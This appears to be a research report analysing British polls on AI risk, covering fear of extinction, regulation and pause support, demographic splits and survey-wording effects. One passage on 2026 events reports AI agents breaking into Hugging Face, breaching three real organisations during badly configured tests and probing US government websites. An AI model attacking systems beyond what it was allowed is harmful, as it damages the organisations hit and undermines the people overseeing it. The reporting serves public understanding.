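| Misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes | 32% |
| Employment and economic disruption | 31% |
| Regulation and corporate power | 27% |
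| Safety and catastrophic risk | 26% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 18% |
| Environmental impact | 15% |
| Creative work and ownership | 10% |

YouGov gives no percentage for the reliability of information, but ranks it second by number of mentions.

About a quarter of the participants therefore raised catastrophe without seeing it on a list, not far below the share who raised jobs. But the theme was much wider than extinction. It covered military uses of AI, weapons and any other serious or large-scale harm, so someone worried about armed drones would count. The opening prompt also invited people to mention their "hopes and concerns for the future", which may have led them to think about long-term dangers.

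People seem to connect AI with extinction or catastrophe more readily when they are asked about AI first. About 9% thought of AI when Elsey and Moss asked about extinction in 2024, while 26% thought of catastrophe when YouGov asked about AI. The breadth of YouGov's catastrophe theme must explain part of the difference.

YouGov counted 1,964 mentions of catastrophic risk, about six for each participant who raised it, and inferred that the subject filled at least half of those participants' interviews. The interviewer may have prompted some of these mentions, because it was a program that adapts to people's answers and so tends to ask more about whatever they have just said.

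YouGov warns that the participants were not nationally representative. They had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, which people who dislike AI may well have refused to do. That could explain why productivity was the most common theme, and it may also mean that the wider public would bring up dangers more often than the participants did.

The results on privacy show how much a survey's format can lower a figure. Only 18% raised privacy in these interviews, although 72% had reported the misuse of personal data as a negative impact in the ONS survey. Few people would conclude from the 18% that the British don't care about privacy, and the figure for those whose first thought about AI was human survival, also 18%, should be read with the same caution.

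### Do everyday worries crowd out worry about extinction?

Attention is limited, so someone preoccupied with losing their job might worry little about human extinction. If that were common, the people who feared extinction and those who feared unemployment would mostly be different people.

YouGov's first-thought question can't test this, because it made people choose. Questions that let people rate each danger separately can, provided the same people answer both. Even without the individual answers, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap between two groups in one survey:

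smallest overlap = share with the first worry + share with the second worry − 100%

In Public First's 2024 survey, 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment and 60% called trying to create a superintelligence dangerous. Because these figures add up to 126%, at least 26% must have given both answers, and as many as 60% could have.

The method fails for stronger fears. In that survey, 24% put the chance of extinction from a superintelligence above 10%, and 66% expected higher unemployment. Those figures add up to only 90%, so the overlap could be anything from nobody to the full 24%. Anyone with the survey's raw data could find the actual overlap with a cross-tabulation, which breaks down the answers to one question by the answers to another.

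Until somebody publishes such a table, the best evidence is indirect. One participant in YouGov's interviews went straight from criminals imitating a child's voice to "the potential loss of control". The interviews as a whole also suggest that people hold several worries at once, since the published percentages for twelve themes add up to 303%, so the average person raised at least three. YouGov doesn't say how many raised both jobs and catastrophe.

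Trends over time also give little support to the idea that one worry crowds out the other. The share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, and concern about everyday uses rose between the two institutes' surveys, whereas crowding out should have made one of them fall. But these were different surveys over different periods, so they show only that both worries can grow in the same country.

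*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger of AI generally worry about others too. One plausible reason is that people who doubt technology companies will act responsibly have grounds to fear both scams and an uncontrollable machine. The pattern could also come from how people answer surveys, because some respondents will say they are "fairly concerned" about almost anything.

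### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the public debate fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that it could not rule out catastrophe.

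*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary people. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The participants came from the United States and the UK, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities.

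Participants in the experiment were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms. This is stronger evidence than any of the polls because the researchers controlled what people read and compared the effects. It also counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about bias or fraud.

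Reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, however, and many critics worry more about governments than about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers have limited budgets and staff, so money spent on studying hypothetical superintelligences could come at the expense of work on fraud, even if every voter cared about both.

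*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the institutional version of this argument. Critics sometimes claim that talk of extinction creates hype and draws investment into AI, which diverts attention from the harm AI already does. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also doubts that more investment would necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But it accepts that distraction could occur if people spoke only of abstract future systems and explicitly played down current problems.

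Some campaigners have a more practical objection, that talking about extinction doesn't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Even if they are right about which messages raise concern, that gives no reason to think that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about losing their jobs.

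## Has worry grown since 2023, and who worries most?

People in Britain became more negative about AI between 2023 and the summer of 2026. It is much less clear whether more of them fear for humanity's survival, because pollsters have rarely repeated a question about extinction, and YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction shows no rise for AI between 2023 and 2025.

Women are more likely than men to see AI mainly as a risk. People who avoid AI dislike AI companies far more than daily users do. Age makes less difference than many people would expect.

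### Which results can be compared?

Two polls can show a change in opinion only if they used the same question. ONS statisticians have asked adults in Great Britain at intervals since November 2023 whether AI brings more risks or more benefits. In *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026), a report for King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues compared answers to a similar question. Ipsos has repeated several questions and published the results in *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) and *The British reserve*. YouGov included its list of causes of extinction in a nine-country survey in August 2025.

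| Source | Answer | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023) | 38% (June 2026) |
| ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (November 2023) | 27% (June 2026) |
| Devlin and colleagues | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Ipsos | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) |
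| Ipsos | AI is having a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) |
| Ipsos | Fear that technological progress is destroying our lives | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) |
| YouGov | AI is one of up to three likely causes of extinction | 17% (2023) | Between 9% and 16% (August 2025) |

Every row except the last shows opinion turning against AI or technology, but none of those six questions mentions human survival, and one doesn't mention AI. Fear that technological progress is destroying our lives reached its highest level since Ipsos first asked about it in 1997, but people may have had smartphones or social media in mind. Ipsos says this fear has doubled since 2013, which implies it started at about 31%, so roughly three-quarters of the increase had happened by 2025.

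The UK government's tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, is of limited help here. Its third wave came out in the winter of 2023–24, and its fourth reported that nearly everyone online had heard of AI and that concerns dominated their perceptions of it. No fifth wave appears to have followed.

The science and technology department, DSIT (2026), has since started a much larger annual survey, with 30,698 respondents from randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. Neither this survey nor King's College London's tracker on AI and work, which began in April 2026, has run long enough to show a trend.

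### Is a four-point rise more than chance?

The change that Devlin and colleagues reported, from 48% to 52%, is small enough to need checking. The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for them between 12 and 15 June 2026. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), which announced the findings, doesn't give the size of the 2023 sample. If it was 2,000, the margin of error on the difference is:

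1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 2,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 2,055) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A four-point rise is larger than that. If opinion had not changed, two random samples of this size would differ by four points or more about one time in 90.

The result is less certain than this suggests. If uneven weighting reduced each sample's precision by a quarter, the margin would rise to about 3.6 points. If the 2023 poll also had only 1,000 respondents, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and chance could explain the whole rise. The figures are also rounded, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere between three and five points.

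Over the same period, the share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. This is mostly the same change rather than separate evidence, because the share who chose neither answer was 14% in both years.

The announcement also doesn't say who ran the 2023 poll. If another firm ran it with a different panel, that alone could produce a gap of a few points. On its own, the King's comparison is modest evidence of a small rise.

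### The larger rise in the ONS survey

The ONS found a far bigger change. The share of people who saw more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The latest survey had 3,510 respondents. If the 2024 survey was about as large, the 13-point rise since then has a margin of error of a little over two points. The ONS samples at random from people who completed one of its earlier surveys, so this margin is more trustworthy than it would be for an opt-in panel, although only 40% responded.

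Some of the increase came from people making up their minds, as the share who didn't know fell from 10% to 5% between 2024 and 2026. But the rise was nearly as large among people with an opinion, 28% of whom saw more risks than benefits in 2024, compared with 40% in 2026.

The ONS also changed the definition of AI that respondents read first. In August 2024 it described programs or machines that learn from data and do tasks "usually done by humans". By June 2026 it added that AI could work "either independently or in cooperation with" humans, and its examples included self-driving vehicles. Driverless cars worried more people than any other use for which the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute published overall figures, so adding them may have made some respondents more likely to answer "more risks".

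Another question in the same survey avoids this problem. The share of respondents who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The last two surveys used the same definition, and the share still rose seven points in ten months. The previous six-point rise took 21 months.

The share of people who expected to benefit fell only slightly, from 38% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. Most of the change seems to have come from people who had been neutral, although the published totals don't show whether individuals changed their answers.

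In June 2026, 38% of people in the ONS survey and 52% in the King's survey saw more risks than benefits. The ONS let people say that the risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did. Only 14% of the King's sample gave any answer other than "more risks" or "more benefits", so its question probably had no such option or made it less prominent. Comparing a 2023 figure from King's with a 2026 figure from the ONS would wrongly suggest that worry had fallen.

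A weaker economy may also have affected opinion. The share of people who told the ONS that employment was an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI may have contributed to that rise, or a weak job market may have made people more likely to see AI as a threat.

### Did fear of extinction grow too?

The share choosing AI on YouGov's list rose from 7% to 17% in 2023. The next published result for AI comes from the nine-country survey, for which YouGov gave only the range across all nine countries, 9% to 16%. The British figure was therefore at least one point lower than in 2023.

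A fall to 15% or 16% could be due to chance, but a fall to 14% or below would probably be real if the British sample was about as large as before. Either way, the list contains no evidence that fear of extinction from AI kept growing up to August 2025, although the ONS was already finding that fewer people were neutral about AI's benefits.

Both trends could be real, because people can become more annoyed by AI, or more afraid for their jobs, without coming to believe that it might kill everyone. Among the 42% in the King's survey who deliberately limited their use of AI, the main concern was the privacy and security of their data. No 2026 repeat of the list is known, so it can't show how worry changed during that year's warnings and security incidents.

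### The warnings and incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported that month, and his colleague Evan Hubinger gave a similar warning. LBC reported that King Charles had also spoken of the "existential dangers" of AI falling into the wrong hands. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest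 models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press (September 2026).

The ONS and Deltapoll finished their June interviews before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so the rise they measured can't be a reaction to either. The same is true of the fear that Opinium recorded for King's College London in April, when 41% of the public said they were afraid of AI and 48% said they would rather avoid it.

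Ipsos published its technology results on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. Some of its respondents may have heard about the July attack, but none could have been reacting to the essay or to OpenAI's pause.

Three sets of results came later or in the middle of the events:

- YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect.
- Public First ran its poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September.
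- Opinium questioned people for LBC later in the month, after the warnings from AI company staff.

These polls measured opinion during an unusual few weeks, but there is no known British result from just before the events to compare any of them with. Politico found that nearly two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but that share might have been much the same in June.

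On 18 September, after a week of warnings, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A rise that continued into September could mean that the warnings frightened people, or that the trend the ONS had already found by June was continuing. To tell which, a pollster would need to measure worry shortly before and after the warnings and check whether it rose faster than it had been rising already.

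Opinium instead asked people whether the warnings had changed their behaviour. About a third of 18 to 34-year-olds said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent coverage. Priya Minhas of Opinium said the conversation about AI was affecting both attitudes and behaviour. But people are unreliable judges of their own motives, and the question gave them a respectable reason for a change that some might have made anyway. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence that frightening headlines can raise worry, but they don't show how much the real news in September raised it.

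### Age

Young adults use AI much more than older people, but they are about as likely to see it mainly as a risk. The ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits. Ipsos found that people of all ages were equally likely to fear that technology was destroying our lives.

Age made a much larger difference to hopes:

| Age group | Think AI will benefit them | Think AI could put their job at risk | Had not knowingly used AI in the past year |
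|---|---|---|---|
| 16–29 | 47% | 47% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 45% | 49% | 18% |
| 50–69 | 28% | 24% | 39% |
| 70 and over | 16% | 4% | 66% |

The job figures include retired people, which explains much of the low result for the oldest group. People over 70 were the most likely to trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions, at 29% compared with 13% of the youngest group.

The King's report found that Generation Z, roughly those born from 1997 onwards, were more likely than Millennials or Baby Boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper Roar News, quoted the report as finding that "a majority are worried about risk" even in Generation Z. Millennials showed the least discomfort.

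Among all adults, 52% saw more risk than benefit, so a small majority of Generation Z giving the same answer would match the rest of the country and would not show that young people see more risk than everyone else. This reading agrees with the ONS, which had a larger sample and found no age gap.

### How can the heaviest users still see more risk?

People often use a technology because it helps them and still worry about what it does to society. A student may find that a chatbot saves her hours of work and also expect it to wipe out the entry-level jobs she hopes to apply for. The ONS asked about personal benefit and overall risk in separate questions, so she could say both that AI will benefit her and that it has more risks than benefits.

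In the student survey from King's College London's research on work, 77% of 1,000 university students in Great Britain used AI at least a few times a month. Students were more hopeful than the public, with 43% calling AI positive for humanity compared with 24% of the public, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. But they were also more likely to expect job losses severe enough to cause civil unrest. The Tab's *KCL study finds a third of students think AI will remove jobs* (2026) put the figures at 34% of students and 22% of the public.

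Young people have more of their careers ahead of them, so they have more to lose if AI replaces workers. An American survey published by the Walton Family Foundation (2026) found that 48% of employed young adults thought the risks of AI in the workplace outweighed its benefits, while 15% thought the opposite. Frequent users also see more of AI's mistakes. Nine in ten of the British students had run into problems with AI, most commonly factual errors (37%) and invented sources (31%).

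Using AI isn't always a free choice. In the King's survey, 70% of adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. One respondent used it every day but wrote, "I really wish it wasn't a thing," so frequent use doesn't always indicate enthusiasm.

Comparing groups instead of individuals may explain part of the puzzle. The young people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry most. The following example shows how regular users can be less worried than non-users at every age while young and old are equally worried overall. The shares who used AI are approximate ONS figures, and the two middle columns are invented.

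| Age group | Used AI | Users who see more risks | Non-users who see more risks | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–29 | 80% | 35% | 50% | 38% |
| 70 and over | 34% | 25% | 45% | 38% |

For the younger group, the calculation is 0.80 × 35 + 0.20 × 50 = 38. In this example, young people worry more than older people with the same habits, but more of them are users, which lowers their average to the same level as the older group's.

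But the young people who use AI and those who see it mainly as a risk can't be entirely different groups. If about 80% of those aged 16 to 29 had used AI in the past year and 38% saw more risks than benefits, at least 18% must have been in both groups, which is nearly half of those who saw more risks.

### People who use AI and people who don't

Differences between AI users and non-users are larger than those between men and women or between age groups. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. Among daily users, 34% had an unfavourable opinion and 41% a favourable one. The unfavourable share rose to 52% among weekly users, 55% among less frequent users, 69% among people who had given AI up and 76% among those who had never used it.

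Former users' views are closer to those of people who have never used AI than to those of current users, which suggests that trying AI isn't enough to reassure people. Some former users probably stopped because they disliked AI or distrusted the companies. If so, daily users seem content partly because people who were unhappy with it had already quit.

Professor Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the King's report, argued that the report disproves technology companies' assumption that the people most familiar with AI will like it most. YouGov's results appear to contradict him, but the invented example above shows that both patterns can occur together, because the King's finding compares generations while YouGov compares people by their own habits. Disliking a company is also different from fearing its products, let alone fearing extinction.

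Worry doesn't necessarily stop people using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of the public used it every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

### Sex, income and education

In the ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men saw more risks than benefits. The gap is more than twice the margin of error for two groups of about 1,750. In the King's work survey, women were also less positive than men about AI's effect on humanity.

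Men and women were equally likely to report each of the negative impacts that the ONS listed, such as cyber crime and the misuse of personal data. But 41% of men thought AI would benefit them, compared with 31% of women, and men were more likely to think it could increase their income (10% against 4%). At least in this survey, women's more negative view seems to come from expecting fewer benefits rather than seeing more dangers.

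People with higher incomes are generally more relaxed about AI. The King's report found them the most likely to embrace it, and Ipsos found that people with higher incomes or higher qualifications were slightly less likely to fear technological progress.

Sippy and colleagues examined education alongside other traits in their chapter on AI for British Social Attitudes. They found that ethnicity, digital skills, income and age were linked to opinions of particular uses of AI, but did not list education. University graduates may be more positive mainly because they tend to earn more and have better digital skills.

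General comparisons can hide strong objections within a group. About 57% of Black respondents in that survey were concerned about facial recognition in policing, against 39% of the public. The researchers linked this to evidence that these systems treat people from ethnic minorities less fairly. But Black and Asian respondents were more likely to see benefits in chatbots, so they weren't more hostile to AI in general.

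### Politics

Party makes little difference to opinions of AI companies, according to TechRadar's account of the YouGov poll. It matters more when people consider a particular policy. In May 2026, YouGov found that 55% to 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of Reform UK voters. The gap probably reflects attitudes to tax as much as attitudes to AI.

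Sippy and colleagues looked at political values instead of parties. They placed respondents to the late 2024 survey on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, based on whether they agreed or disagreed with sets of statements. They then compared the third of people at one end of each scale with the third at the other. The figures below are average net benefit scores, which range from −3 to +3 and are positive where benefits outweighed concerns.

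| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
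| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were more positive about every use except driverless cars. The gap was widest for assessing welfare claims, followed by facial recognition, and very small for language models and cancer scans.

Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed mostly in how concerned they were. Almost equal shares thought mental health chatbots would be beneficial (36% on the left and 35% on the right), but 68% of left-wing respondents were concerned about them, compared with 59% of right-wing respondents.

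The pattern is less regular on the libertarian–authoritarian scale. People with authoritarian views were much more favourable when AI helped the state police people or check their claims. Those with libertarian views gave higher scores to driverless cars and care robots. The researchers suggested that these technologies might appeal to them by giving people more choice.

Right-wing people could have scored higher because they differed in age or income, so the researchers used linear regression to estimate how scores varied with political values among people of similar age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Right-wing views were still associated with higher scores for every use except driverless cars, and authoritarian views with higher scores for five of the eight uses. Most of the links were weak, and even the widest left–right gap, 0.8 points, was only about an eighth of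 the full scale.

The chapter also cites American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but oppose regulation. In Britain the right was less concerned than the left, so American findings about politics and AI may not hold in the UK. These scores don't show who worries most about advanced AI, and nobody appears to have published a British comparison that does. When YouGov asked about extinction in 2022, the party rankings on likely causes were the opposite of those on support for contingency plans.

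### How does Britain compare with other countries?

In YouGov's nine-country survey, people in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia were consistently more pessimistic about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Among Britons, 25% had a positive attitude to AI and nearly 40% a negative one, compared with 37% and 21% in Spain, the most favourable country.

Britons stood out most for their pessimism about work. Two-thirds (66%) expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, a share matched only in Australia. YouGov also subtracted the share who thought AI had harmed an area of life from the share who thought it had helped. For job security, Britain scored −56, the lowest of the nine countries, while Italy scored +6 and Spain +10. Britain was also lowest on creative culture, at −25, compared with +30 in Spain.

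The countries differed much less on extinction, with between 9% and 16% of people picking AI from the list. Britons were unusually pessimistic about jobs, but not unusually afraid that AI would end humanity. Politico's six-country poll in September 2026 also found a fairly narrow range, although the UK was near the top.

Ipsos found that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Only 29% of Britons were excited by them, compared with an average of 51%. Britain was also the third least positive country in the survey about AI's effect on the world.

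Differences in how people take part can distort these comparisons. YouGov uses online panels, which suit nine wealthy countries where most people have internet access. In poorer countries, online samples are likely to overrepresent educated city dwellers, who may be keener on new technology. Including such samples in an international average could make Britain look more unusual than it is.

Face-to-face and telephone interviews can reach people who are offline, but some people give more moderate or agreeable answers to an interviewer than they would on a screen. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew interviewed people by telephone in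 the UK and in person in countries such as India and Kenya, while Americans answered through a probability panel, mostly online. These differences in method may explain a gap of a few points between two countries, but they are unlikely to explain one as large as that between the United States and South Korea.

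## What do people want governments and companies to do?

Most people in Britain want stricter regulation of AI, and even larger majorities want companies to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. Opinion is more divided on slowing, pausing or stopping development. In September 2026, 69% of UK adults told Opinium that there should be more regulation, but only 18% wanted companies to stop developing the most powerful systems altogether.

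Campaigners and think tanks paid for many of the polls on these questions, and the wording often suits the sponsor's case.

### More regulation, a pause or a stop?

Opinium polled the public for the radio station LBC after the September warnings from AI company staff. LBC published these results:

| View or behaviour | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| There should be more regulation of AI | 69% |
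| There should be less regulation of AI | 6% |
| Pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist | 37% |
| Stop development of the most powerful systems altogether | 18% |
| Have stopped using AI, or use it less, because of the warnings | Almost 25% |

If people could choose only one answer about development, 55% wanted either a pause or a stop. Since 69% wanted more regulation of AI companies, at least 14% must then have wanted regulation without a pause or a stop.

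A pause "until stronger safeguards are in place" could last a few weeks or several decades, depending on what counts as a safeguard and who decides. A headline that 55% want AI development halted would be accurate but would group people who want better testing with people who never want a more powerful system. Public First's poll for Politico that month asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and between 45% and 51% in each of the six countries chose the pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

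Most of those who had changed their own behaviour were using AI less rather than giving it up. Even a small reduction, such as from ten chatbot questions a week to eight, would count.

LBC's article doesn't give the sample size, the dates of the interviews or the exact questions. Opinium's tables should contain all three, since the firm belongs to the British Polling Council. The majority for more regulation is too large to be due to chance in a sample of any usual size, but people who had just answered a question about doomsday warnings might be more willing to support a pause.

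### What did ControlAI's polls find?

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned two British polls from YouGov. The first ran on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit. The second, on 16 and 17 January 2025, had 2,344 respondents. The figures below come from ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*.

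| Proposal | Support, October 2023 | Support, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers prove that systems are safe before release | – | 87% |
| Hold companies liable for harm | 79% | 82% |
| Require a government institute to test advanced models | – | 82% |
| Set up a global watchdog | 78% | – |
| Monitor large clusters of computers | – | 76% |
| Ban AI that could break out of its environment | – | 75% |
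| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | – |
| Prevent AI from quickly becoming superhuman | 74% | 73% |
| Require licences | – | 71% |
| Ban AI that could repeatedly improve itself | – | 63% |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% | 60% |
| Slow down the increase in AI's capabilities | 57% | – |

ControlAI's summaries paraphrase the questions and leave out their order and any text that respondents read before answering. Two figures in the same row may therefore come from questions that were worded differently. For instance, the 2023 question about a ban was about an international treaty. Even so, there is no sign that support for a ban grew over those 15 months.

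Support for preventing superhuman AI depends heavily on whether the question includes the word "quickly". In 2023, 74% wanted public policy to prevent AI from quickly acquiring superhuman abilities, but only 60% wanted policy to prevent this outright. At least 14% therefore supported a delay without supporting a permanent barrier. The gap was wider in an American poll by the AI Policy Institute. According to the campaign group PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, 70% supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities and 49% supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI.

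Slowing AI down was less popular in 2023 than banning its most advanced form, probably because slower progress could delay products people already use or hope for, while a ban on superhuman AI would only rule out something that doesn't exist. Among the proposals for which ControlAI gave an opposition figure, slowing down had the highest, at 24%, compared with 8% for the global watchdog.

ControlAI's 60% support for a ban and Opinium's 18% support for a complete stop are also compatible. Opinium asked about the most powerful systems, which include some already in use, and offered a pause as an alternative. Many people who would support a ban on smarter-than-human AI if that were the only option might choose a pause if it were offered.

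### Can a sponsored poll be trusted?

The British Polling Council's warning about polls commissioned by pressure groups applies to ControlAI's polls. The most serious objection to them is that the proposals were too easy to support. Making companies liable for harm or requiring them to prove that a product is safe sounds like common sense, and ControlAI's summaries mention no question that asked respondents to weigh such rules against their drawbacks.

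In 2023, according to ControlAI, poll respondents supported every regulation they were asked about. One was a requirement to register large training runs, the computing jobs in which a company builds a model by having it learn from data. Only 18% said they didn't know, although few people would have come across the term. ControlAI found the result impressive because people supported the idea "in spite of the technical nature of these questions".

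The 74% to 8% result may not reflect considered opinions about training runs. People who didn't understand the term were probably reacting to the general idea of making technology companies register something. If they had answered at random, the result would have been closer to an even split. But dislike of technology companies, or some people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, could have produced the same result.

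ControlAI's main defence is that support crossed political lines. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Leave and Remain voters wanted to prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. NatCen's British Social Attitudes chapter *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support, suggesting that digital skills and income may influence attitudes to regulation more than political orientation does. However, support for the treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI was higher among Leave voters (69%) than Remain voters (60%).

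A sponsor can also point out that respondents distinguished between proposals. Support in the 2025 poll ranged from 87% for proof of safety to 60% for a ban, which would be hard to explain if people had agreed with everything.

A better test is whether sponsors with other interests get similar answers. The think tank ITIF says its mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation. Its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, worked with Public First on the 2024 poll of more than 2,000 UK adults. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* reports that 70% of respondents wanted to hold AI companies legally accountable for negative outcomes and 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content immediately. ControlAI's 2023 figure for liability was 9 points higher. The sponsor or the wording may explain the difference, but both polls found a large majority in favour.

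The ITIF and ControlAI results on bans are harder to compare. ITIF reported that a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported. Such a ban would stop work on cancer detection as well as on superintelligence, so a person could oppose it and still support ControlAI's narrower ban.

The government had its own interest in polling on safety because it hosted the 2023 summit. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which Deltapoll carried out, found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries. According to PauseAI, AISCC, a group that works on public communication about AI safety, found that 83% of people in the UK wanted proof of safety before release. Support for safety testing is probably the most reliable finding in this area, because it appears in polls for both the government and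 its critics.

### How each side asks about caution

Sponsors can also attach the word "caution", or something like it, to whichever activity they want to restrain.

| Sponsor | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luminate, a foundation (2023) | A "slower and safer" approach to AI | 71% in favour |
| ControlAI (2023) | Slowing the increase in AI's capabilities | 57% in favour, 24% against |
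| Center for Data Innovation (2024) | Policymakers moving cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences | 56% in favour |
| Center for Data Innovation (2024) | Moving responsibly at the expense of speed, or moving fast to stay at the frontier | 43% responsibly, 39% fast |
| King's College London (2026) | Close regulation of AI firms, even if it slows development and innovation | 66% in favour |

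Luminate's "slower and safer" wording combines a drawback with a benefit. People who want safer AI but don't want to wait for it have no suitable answer, and most of them would probably agree because of the word "safer". Luminate's *Move slow and fix things* also reported a plainer question, on which 42% said companies were releasing AI at an unsafe pace and 17% said the pace was safe. The 42% is a more cautious estimate of how many people objected to the speed.

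The Center for Data Innovation's question about new laws worked in the opposite direction, because it mentioned unintended consequences of regulation, which few people would want, but not the consequences of regulating too late. A person could reasonably want both careful lawmakers and careful AI companies, and ControlAI and the Center for Data Innovation could each count that person as a supporter.

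American polls show how much such choices can change a result. AI Impacts, a research project, compared several questions about the speed of AI development. When Public First included the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39% chose it and 33% wanted development to slow down. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing down to developing AI more quickly. In another, 82% agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments. Few people want to speed up, so a question that offers only faster or slower pushes those who are content with the present pace towards "slower".

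### What happens when a question names a cost?

When pollsters mention a policy's drawback, they find less support for it, because some people who like the policy care more about something it would damage. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 favour strict rules for AI when no drawback is mentioned, but 25 of those 70 care more about keeping up with other countries. If pollsters mentioned that the rules would make it harder to keep up, only 45 people would be in favour, even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. The lower figure measures how many people would accept this drawback to get the rules, rather than how many like the rules.

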